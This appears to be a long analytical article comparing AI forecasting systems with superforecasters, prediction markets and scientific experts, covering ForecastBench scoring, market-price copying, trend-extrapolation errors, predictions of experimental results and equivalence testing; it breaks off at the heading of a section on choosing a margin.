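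He had doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights near the limits of human knowledge. He dropped that objection after they solved important open problems in mathematics.

He still thinks people generally have better judgment than AI systems, because living in the world has taught them how things tend to turn out. But he now suspects that forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed evidence.

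For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDF files. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Few human forecasters would do either for a single question. These examples suggest that AI systems could pass the best humans mainly by knowing more, but they come from someone who works with the company, and two examples are too few to establish how often this happens. They do fit the advice of bot builders after the spring tournament, many of whom named the quality of research as the main bottleneck.

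De Neufville says AI systems are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning, make mistakes with probability and miss connections that other forecasters would notice. He expects these faults to be harder to fix than unreadable web pages, and points out that people have them too.

Metaculus forecasters give a 98% chance that an AI system will beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030 (*AI system beat human pros in forecasting tournament by 2030*). A single win is enough, so this doesn't mean they expect AI systems to be much better than people. If the two sides were equal, AI systems would have an even chance in each tournament and would win at least one of the next six about 98% of the time.

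## Benchmarks and market prices as yardsticks

An automated benchmark can give AI systems hundreds of new questions every two weeks, far more than the 99 that counted in Metaculus's spring comparison. No team of experts could keep answering that many, so the human scores go out of date. ForecastBench, the main benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, still uses human forecasts from July 2024.

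### How ForecastBench works

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench*. As in Metaculus's tournaments, every question is about something nobody knows yet. In the current version, half are "dataset questions", which a program writes by filling templates with figures from sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance and a database of armed conflicts. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a certain 30 days than its recent average. Forecasters give a probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

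The other half of ForecastBench's questions are "market questions", such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these platforms publish their users' combined forecast instead of a trading price, but ForecastBench treats both as the market price.

In 2024, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of these questions, and the superforecasters clearly beat the best model. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives Brier scores of 0.096 for the superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and about 0.122 for the best models, which had seen the market prices.

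### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Newer AI systems have not answered any of the questions that the superforecasters did, and one set of questions may be easier than the other, so the two groups' raw Brier scores are hard to compare. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) presented a "difficulty-adjusted" Brier score to deal with this.

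A market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.10 on questions where the price scored 0.12, and another scores 0.08 on questions where the price scored 0.07. The second has the better raw score, but the first ranks higher because it beat the market by 0.02, while the second lost to it by 0.01. The researchers then add the same constant to every forecaster's result, which makes it look like an ordinary Brier score.

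Dataset questions have no market price, so the researchers estimate their difficulty from the scores of models that answered several sets. If a model scores 0.15 on an early set and 0.18 on a later one, the later set is probably about 0.03 harder, and a newer model's 0.14 on the later set is equivalent to about 0.11 on the early one. The actual calculation makes this adjustment for all forecasters and questions at once.

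This assumes that the older model forecasts as well as it used to, but its knowledge of the world becomes dated. Later questions would then look harder than they are, which would overstate the skill of newer models. The Forecasting Research Institute limits the problem by excluding models more than a year past the end of their training data, as the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line*.

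### The gap from 2024 to July 2026

| | Superforecasters | Best AI systems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 round (unadjusted) | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 |

The superforecasters' score changes as more of their questions resolve and the difficulty adjustment shifts, even though their forecasts stay the same. The gap between their score and an AI system's is therefore more informative than either score alone.

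In October 2025, the institute drew a straight line through past progress and projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. By March 2026, the projected date had slipped to March 2027. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, put the same data on a new scale, the Brier Index, and projected May 2027. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Forecasters in a survey published in February 2026 were more cautious. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

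Progress was faster than any of these dates implied. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. The figures for the xAI and Google systems were 14 to 16%, so the results are also compatible with those two systems being slightly less accurate than superforecasters.

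Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. AI systems have an advantage on those questions because much of the work is looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened.

The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still relied on the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

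### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, objects that AI companies keep improving their systems while the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is sound despite the company's commercial interest.

Good Judgment also thinks that exercise was a poor test of superforecasting, partly because people worked largely alone. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that about eight people answered each question, under severe time pressure. The company's clients normally get at least 16 forecasters, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. AI developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect and can prepare for them.

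A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future?* raised the opposite objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of several people rather than with an individual. This difference matters less for Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models.

One survey respondent also pointed out that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Early leads have disappeared before. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one was still above them in April.

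The institute had already conceded much of this. In its July post, it warned that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age and that the results may change as more questions resolve. It also said the results fit parity better than a lead for AI. Good Judgment's reply is out of date in one respect. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's report that Pros led the bots by a large margin, but Wilson has since found almost no gap.

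A new human round would fix the dates, but if superforecasters now use AI for research, it would measure people with AI tools.

The benchmark also covers only yes-or-no questions about what will happen. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. The experts he spoke to thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

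### Models that copy the market price

ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets AI systems see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. It gave exactly the listed price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of it. These close matches are stronger evidence of copying than the correlation, because good forecasters who work separately also tend to agree. Staying this close to the market price was enough to make GPT-4.5 the best model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

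Dominus measured how much the market price helps models, using 30 ForecastBench runs in which they answered the same questions with and without it. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored about 70.9, so the models' changes to it seem to have made their forecasts worse.

Good Judgment complains that nobody has examined whether the newer leaders copy prices too. Cassi describes its system in Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The system makes its own forecast, then has a language model reconsider if the forecast is far from the market price. This step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01, when the gap to the superforecasters was 0.017.

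The superforecasters also had the market price. Dominus found it on all 90 market questions in their set, and one superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi's use of prices therefore gave it no unfair advantage, but a good score on market questions may come largely from the traders. To measure a forecaster's own contribution, researchers have to compare the forecasts with the price.

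### Does any system beat the price?

The market price is a hard benchmark to beat because it combines what many people know. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The analysis found that collective forecasts on four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

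Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because some of the 527 would appear to beat the price by luck. Two came close:

| Entry | Improvement on the price (Brier score) | 95% interval | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system, May 2026 | 0.022 | 0.006 to 0.040 | 0.004 |
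| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.035 | 0.017 |

Dominus found that the 442 entries scored worse than the price on the day the forecasts were due, but describes this as the price they were given. The price shown to forecasters was ten days older and less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077, so an entry that copied it perfectly would tend to lose to the newer one. On the public leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries failed to beat the newer price, and 204 failed to beat the older one. The newer price is still a reasonable comparison for systems that can search the web, since they could have looked it up.

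The finding that no entry beat the price is also weaker than it sounds. To pass the correction on its own, an entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001. Dominus calculated p-values by drawing 2,000 random samples of each entry's questions, which can't give a value below 0.0005, so even a system with a large, real advantage could not have passed on its own. The best p-value was 0.004, so more samples would not have changed the result, but a test this strict can easily miss a modest advantage.

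Dominus gives the uncorrected p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always going to be the human comparator. But the institute singled out Cassi because it had scored well on market questions, so Cassi's uncorrected p-value overstates the evidence.

Most entries add no information to an up-to-date market price. Cassi and the superforecasters may add a little, but there is too little data to be sure. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.02, and about four times as many for 0.01. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. Half of the benchmark's market questions also have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which usually leaves little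 room for improvement. If the price is 3% and the event doesn't happen, even a perfect forecast would improve the Brier score by only 0.0009.

### How a worse forecast can improve the price

A system that is less accurate than the market may still have information that traders lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was slightly less accurate than the market price on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. Combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone.

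Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this happens. Let d be the model's forecast minus the price, and e the price minus the outcome (1 or 0). If a forecaster moves the price some fixed fraction of the way towards the model's forecast, the largest possible improvement in the Brier score is

(average of d × e)² / (average of d²)

The improvement depends on whether the model tends to disagree with the market when the market is wrong. Suppose a market gives 60% to two equally common kinds of event, one of which happens 50% of the time and the other 70%. A model gives them 20% and 60%. The model is much worse than the market, but moving the price a quarter of the way towards its forecasts gives 50% and 60%. This corrects the first price and leaves the second unchanged, which halves the avoidable error from 0.01 to 0.005.

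The test used 4,974 past questions and four openly available models that could not search for news. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, which came from markets, crowds and statistical models. Adding the models' forecasts to the existing ones still improved them by 3.4%, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.9%. The models helped more in markets with few traders, perhaps because prices in those markets leave out more information.

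A model could add only about half as much to an existing forecast when it was shown that forecast first. ForecastBench shows models the market price, which may therefore raise their scores but make their forecasts less useful to someone who already has the price.

### Federal Reserve decisions and elections

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the AI did about as well as the market. Superforecasters did better than both. The AI's explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based trackers, and the newspaper concluded that the AI couldn't yet tell when the market was wrong.

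Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters scored 0, while a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.006 and one of 88% would have scored 0.014. If the Fed had left rates alone, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible score. One meeting can't show whether they were right to be certain, and the whole test covers only about 14 decisions because the Fed schedules eight a year.

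These decisions also leave little room for improvement. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which the outcome priced as most likely on Kalshi, a prediction market, occurred for every decision studied. Other forecasters were wrong only once, in September 2024, when the Fed made a larger cut than many of them expected. When all forecasters usually predict the right decision, they differ mainly in how confident they are.

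The superforecasters' longer record against the market is better evidence. Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, summarizing another Financial Times article, reports that they were 30% more accurate than futures prices on average in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as saying they also beat the market in 2023.

Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market prices can't avoid following a market overreaction. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung to imply an end to rate rises, but superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. The criticism is fair for a system that follows the market, but it doesn't apply to AI in general, because a developer can have the system make its forecast before it sees a price.

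Superforecasters also did better than Polymarket on 16 US Senate races in November 2026, in a comparison that included no AI system. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives their Brier score as 0.086 and the market's as 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. Good Judgment did the scoring itself, and the races were not independent. Superforecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won, so a single correct view of the national mood could explain much of the lead.

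### Why trading profits are ambiguous

A trader can have a real advantage without having better judgment than experts, so trading profits don't prove forecasting skill. Suppose the founder of a company that builds forecasting bots says that one of them turned $100 into $1 million on a prediction market. The founder has a company to promote, and people who lose their $100 rarely announce it. Luck alone would still be an unlikely explanation for any one trader, because the chance of turning $100 into $1 million with fair bets is at most 1 in 10,000.

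One such advantage is speed. If a contract that pays $1 if a bill passes costs 50 cents, and a senator then announces a decisive vote in favour, a bot that reads the announcement within a second can buy at 50 cents, a minute before everyone agrees that the contract is worth 90. Another advantage is coverage, because a program can watch thousands of small markets and find the few mispriced contracts, which an expert would also have noticed if she had looked. It can also choose markets full of weak traders, such as fans who bet on their own team.

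Profit can also fail to reflect good judgment. If a trader can find even-money bets that win 60% of the time, she has an excellent record. But if she stakes all her money on every bet, her chance of losing it all within ten bets is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that an experiment called Prediction Arena gave six leading models real money to trade with for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% of their money on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was only 1.1%. The models' judgment is unlikely to have been that much better on one platform than on the other, so the results are hard to interpret. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who run a competing benchmark, prefer to have AI systems state probabilities and to compare their Brier scores with the market price's. On that measure, a system that repeats the price scores zero, and the size of its bets doesn't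 matter.

Researchers can also measure forecasting and betting skill separately. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches and place a virtual $100 bet on each, using betting odds for comparison. This design can show whether a model that makes money also gives more accurate probabilities than the odds, although 104 matches are probably too few to detect a small advantage.

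### Where stronger models forecast worse

More capable models usually forecast better. But *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found an exception when growth has been accelerating and may suddenly stop, as in an epidemic or a housing bubble.

The researchers asked about 30 models for a range of possible values instead of a yes-or-no probability. Each model gave five figures, including a low one that the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below and a high one that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The researchers then correlated forecast quality with the models' general capability, measured by an index of many benchmarks. In the table, a negative correlation means that more capable models made worse forecasts.

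| What the models forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated strategy game, longest forecasts | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth followed by a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices after 2005, three years ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles cases in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent influenza seasons | +0.14 (not significant) |

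Stronger models were better at spotting accelerating growth and extended it further into the future. Their low estimates hardly changed, but their high estimates rose with the trend and were far above the outcome when the growth stopped. When growth is steady, extending the trend causes much smaller errors, and stronger models did better in these cases even when a crash followed.

Yes-or-no questions can hide this failure. Suppose two models give a 90% chance that a town will have more than 500 cases of a disease next month, and it has 1,000. Both get a Brier score of 0.01, even if one gave a 10% chance of more than 3,000 cases and the other a 10% chance of more than 50,000. Merrill and colleagues used a score that in effect averages the Brier score over every possible threshold, so it penalizes the second model's extreme forecast. In the strategy game, stronger models did worse on this score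 but better on yes-or-no questions.

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trends had broken, which puts any model that extends a trend at a disadvantage. The measles result is more convincing because it covers 1,339 outbreaks over 35 seasons, and the researchers did not select them for how they ended. Stronger models were better at forecasting measles two weeks ahead (a correlation of +0.64) but worse at about 12 weeks or more. Their high figures were closer to the peaks of severe outbreaks but too high for the more common ordinary ones.

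Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. Stronger models forecast COVID-19 better when the researchers named the country and the start date. The same kind of information made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models could nearly always identify the crisis when asked. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, its output mentioned that a currency reform might stabilize them, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

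The study had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show that experts would have done better. People, too, may extend a trend too far. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to add ForecastBench questions that forecasters answer with a range of values, which would let it test superforecasters and AI systems on this kind of forecast.

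## Predicting the results of scientific experiments

Scientists and language models can both predict an experiment's result from a description of its methods. Models beat specialists by wide margins in two tests of this ability. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, asked models and neuroscientists to pick a study's real result from two versions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked models and AI researchers which of two ideas would work better. Models and experts did about equally well on *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a newer test made up mostly of open questions.

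| What they predicted | Questions | Human comparator | Humans correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of neuroscience studies | 200 | 171 neuroscientists, working alone | 63.4% | 81.4% |
| Which AI research idea works better | 45 | Panels of five researchers | 48.9% | 64.4% |
| Results in physics, chemistry and biology | 405 | Experts in related fields | About 20% | 14–26% |

### How BrainBench works

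In BrainBench, a test by Luo and colleagues, the task is to tell an original abstract from a version with altered results. The test uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the results in each abstract but left the background and methods unchanged. For example, they might swap the roles of two brain regions, or turn a decrease into an increase and change later sentences to match.

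The models did not answer in words. Instead, the researchers calculated each version's perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. The 81.4% is an average over 15 models, all of which beat the experts.

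The experts' 63.4% accuracy is an average for individuals, and a team would probably have done better. If five such experts had independent errors, their majority vote would be right 74% of the time. Beating the models would take eleven, or more if they shared some errors, as real experts do.

### Memorised abstracts and clues in the text

The models might have recognised abstracts from their training data. Luo and colleagues checked for this by comparing how well a standard program could compress each text with how well the model predicted it. If a text is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. Scientific papers known to be in one model's training data didn't show it either, so the check can't rule out that an abstract appeared once in a model's training data.

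Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the earlier abstracts were more likely to have circulated before publication. Luo and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out the test abstracts and all preprints. The largest of these models scored 72%, still well above the experts.

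The models might also have succeeded only because the altered sentences sounded unnatural. But they did much worse when the researchers removed the rest of the abstract. They did somewhat better when the surrounding text came from other studies in the same subfield, but still worse than with the real abstract. The models were therefore using the background and methods of the particular study.

The background itself could still contain clues to the results. Scientists write abstracts after they know the results, so an abstract that opens with a gene's role in memory loss probably won't report that the gene has no effect on memory. The experts could see the same clues, so the comparison was fair in this respect. But both the experts and the AI systems might predict less accurately from a plan written before the experiment.

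It is also unclear how much the models' success depends on knowledge of the brain. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also did well on BrainBench. Models evidently don't need to read as people do to find useful patterns, but some of those patterns may concern how neuroscientists write rather than how the brain works.

### How strong the experts were

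Luo and colleagues recruited the neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. The recruits had ten years' experience on average, although 69 of the 171 were still students. Each answered nine questions from across neuroscience, so they were often tested outside their speciality. The researchers dropped answers given in under five seconds, which removes careless clicks but not answers from people who read hastily.

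Among the fifth of answers where experts rated their own knowledge highest, accuracy rose only to 66.2%. This suggests that unfamiliar topics explain little of the gap. However, some of those answers came from people who rated their expertise at only about 50 out of 100, so the result doesn't show how well specialists would have done.

The researchers also excluded anyone who admitted looking things up. The models couldn't search either, but they had already been trained on much of the literature. Neuroscientists would normally consult it before planning a study. BrainBench therefore shows that models outperform neuroscientists who answer from memory, which is a weaker claim than outperforming neuroscientists who can consult the literature.

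### Open questions in the natural sciences

Sehwag and colleagues made a harder test from papers that first appeared after March 2025. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, and the rest asked for a description or a number. The best of the 15 models scored 26%, six points above the experts, though the top score among 15 models usually reflects some luck. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would give a score of about 10 to 13%, and the weakest models scored hardly any higher.

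When the researchers removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions, nearly all the models did worse. Recognising the right result is easier than producing it, so BrainBench probably overstates how well a model could predict a result without seeing the options. It may overstate the experts' ability too, and this experiment doesn't show whether the models or the experts benefit more from seeing the options.

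The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Both rated each question from 1 to 5 by how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the questions they rated lowest and 80% on those they rated highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, so a scientist could rely on the experts' most confident predictions when planning, but not on the models'.

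On BrainBench, the models were more often right when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the difference in perplexity between the two versions of each abstract, whereas the models in SciPredict had to state their confidence, which may not reflect the probabilities they calculate.

About three-quarters of Sehwag and colleagues' experts had doctorates, and the researchers tried to match them to 33 subfields. The matching was imperfect, since the list of specialities for the particle physics questions includes zoology. True specialists might have scored higher, and so might current models, since the ones tested date from 2025 or earlier.

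### Choosing between AI research ideas

Wen and colleagues chose human experts with more relevant expertise and gave them more time. They recruited five researchers for each of five topics in language AI, and 68% of the researchers had published on their topic. Each researcher spent about nine minutes per question, and the majority's answer counted as the group's answer.

The questions came from published papers that had compared two methods on several benchmarks, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search older papers. The model was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, but only 45 of these were used to compare it with panels of people. On those 45, the model got 29 right and the panels got 22. Random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time.

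Together, the best researchers, one per topic, answered 27 of the 45 questions correctly, only two fewer than the model. This figure overstates the researchers' ability because Wen and colleagues chose them by their scores on the same questions. Even so, 45 questions are too few to show that the model beats the best experts.

Newer methods usually win in published comparisons, because researchers tend to publish methods that beat older ones. The model could have scored well by picking the newer method, but it was about as accurate when the older method won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea's description didn't mislead it either. Wen and colleagues then tested 289 other possible clues that a language model had suggested. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when a clue favoured the winner and 68.5% when it didn't, so such clues can explain only part of the model's success.

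The model also predicted the results of 33 comparisons from unpublished projects and got 21 right. It could not have memorised these results, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, and no experts answered the same questions.

Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which is a little harsh, because a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%. Each model answered every question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and an inconsistent pair of answers counted as wrong.

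Newer models can do this kind of task without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 ideas would change the performance of machine-learning programs, then compared the predictions with actual runs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, but it underestimated the largest changes.

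This result may overstate how useful the models are for choosing experiments. Half of the ideas were meant to make performance worse, and spotting those is probably easier than choosing among ideas that are all meant to help. The study also included no human forecasters, so Wen and colleagues' small sample remains the better evidence on whether models beat AI researchers.

### Social science and economics

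In the social sciences, language models have roughly matched people's combined forecasts. The main evidence comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, for which Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. These experiments typically compare the answers of people who were shown a message with those of people who weren't.

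Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of many different Americans in each experimental group, then took the difference between the groups as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as good as that of human forecasters. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, which they say could not have been in the model's training data.

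The final version, which *Nature* published in 2026, describes GPT-4's accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts. It adds 606 effects from 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once. GPT-4's forecasts correlated less strongly with those effects, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) also found similar accuracy in a single large experiment, where GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts.

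Predictions can correlate highly with the true results and still have large errors. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4 overestimated the effects in the survey experiments, so its predictions would be more useful for choosing the best of several messages than for deciding whether any of them is worth the cost.

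*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) also argues that simulated answers can look realistic without being useful for prediction. A model may correctly simulate that 60% of people support a policy but be wrong about whether a message would change their minds. Accuracy may also depend on the subject. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics, but more difficulty with those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

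The newest study, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), avoids several of these problems. Vivalt gave models researchers' registered study plans, so the descriptions were much less likely to contain clues from the results. The models predicted the size of each effect without searching the web. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers whose results first appeared after its training data ended.

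Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On an exam where marks have a standard deviation of 20, that is about one mark. Most of the real effects were small too, so comparing squared errors is more informative. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

Better forecasting can't remove all of the remaining error, because a trial with a limited number of participants measures an effect imprecisely. For the questions where Vivalt could estimate this imprecision, it accounted for nearly 40% of Astra's squared error.

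Vivalt's models were also better at stating their uncertainty than those in SciPredict. Their ranges were meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did so 75 to 83% of the time. Errors also tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. The study shows that the models' predictions are useful, but it doesn't show that they are better than an expert's, because no economists forecast the same results.

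### Why wide reading may help more here than in politics

Luo and colleagues also gave one model extra training on about 123,000 full neuroscience articles and 333,000 abstracts, which improved its BrainBench score by 3 percentage points. Someone who read one article a day would need more than 330 years to finish the full articles alone. Wide reading is especially useful when the relevant evidence is scattered across many small, noisy studies. Brain cells work the same way from one decade to the next, so a pattern in papers from 2005 can help predict a result in 2023.

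Political forecasters probably gain less from this kind of reading. A ceasefire may depend on what two leaders decided last week, and forecasters can't learn that by reading thousands of articles about earlier wars. A skilled forecaster can also read much of the important news about a single question in a few days.

The models and the experts seem to have different strengths. On BrainBench, questions that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others too (an average correlation of 0.75), but the correlation between models and experts was only 0.15. Combining the judgments of models and experts was more accurate than using either alone.

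Training on a wide range of text may also explain why models did better against neuroscientists than against people forecasting survey experiments. Most knowledge about brain cells comes from research, but everyone has experience of how people react to a message. The SciPredict results fit this explanation less well, because such training should have helped the models there too.

Some of the models' larger lead in science may also come from facing weaker forecasters. Unlike superforecasters and Metaculus Pros, the scientists in these studies qualified through their training or research, which doesn't show that they are unusually good at predicting results.

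## How to test "approximately as good as experts"

Most of the newest comparisons of AI systems with top forecasters found no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because a small study can miss a large difference. In the fourth quarter of 2024, for example, Metaculus's bot team scored −8.9 against the Pros, with a 95% interval from −18.8 to 1.0. The difference was not significant because the interval includes zero, but the best estimate was that the bots gave what happened only 91% as much probability as the Pros did, and the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 83%.

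The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 claim of parity also rests on differences that were not significant, and the institute did not state how large a gap would still count as parity. Metaculus was more careful, writing that its spring 2026 result "should not be confused with a tie".

### Testing for equivalence

To show that bots and experts forecast about equally well, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They test two hypotheses, that the bots are worse by at least that margin and that they are better by at least that margin. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the two groups are equivalent within the margin. They can run the same test more quickly by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference, which leaves out 5% at each end, lies entirely within the margin.

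In spring 2026, the bot team scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, or 3.62 points on either side. With 99 questions, that distance is 1.98 standard errors, so one standard error (the typical effect of luck on the average) is about 1.8 points. A 90% interval extends 1.66 standard errors, or 3.0 points, so it runs from −4.3 to 1.8. The result therefore establishes equivalence at a margin of 5 points but not at 3.

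The summer score of −0.26 was closer to zero but is weaker evidence of parity. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 means the score was about 0.08 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was about 3.2 points. The 90% interval then runs from about −5.5 to 5.0, which extends below −5, so the score narrowly fails the test for parity within 5 points. Wilson's p-value for the change between the two seasons implies a standard error of about 3.1, which leads to the same conclusion.

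Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of about −1.0 and a 90% interval from −3.6 to 1.6. That would show parity with a margin of 4 points, but still not with a margin of 3. But the bots and some of their underlying models changed between seasons, so the combined score averages two different teams.

A non-inferiority test is one-sided: it checks only that the bots are not worse than the experts by more than the margin. The Swedish breast-screening trial used this kind of test, with a margin of a 20% increase in interval cancers. If the interval for a bot team's advantage over the experts ran from −2 to 9 points, the team would be non-inferior at a margin of 3 points but not equivalent, because it might be much better. People who buy forecasts usually need only non-inferiority, because they have no reason to reject bots that beat the experts.

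With enough questions, a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. If the bots scored −1 over 10,000 questions with the same spread as in spring, the 90% interval would run from −1.3 to −0.7. The bots would be worse than the Pros but would still count as equivalent under a 3-point margin.

### Choosing a margin

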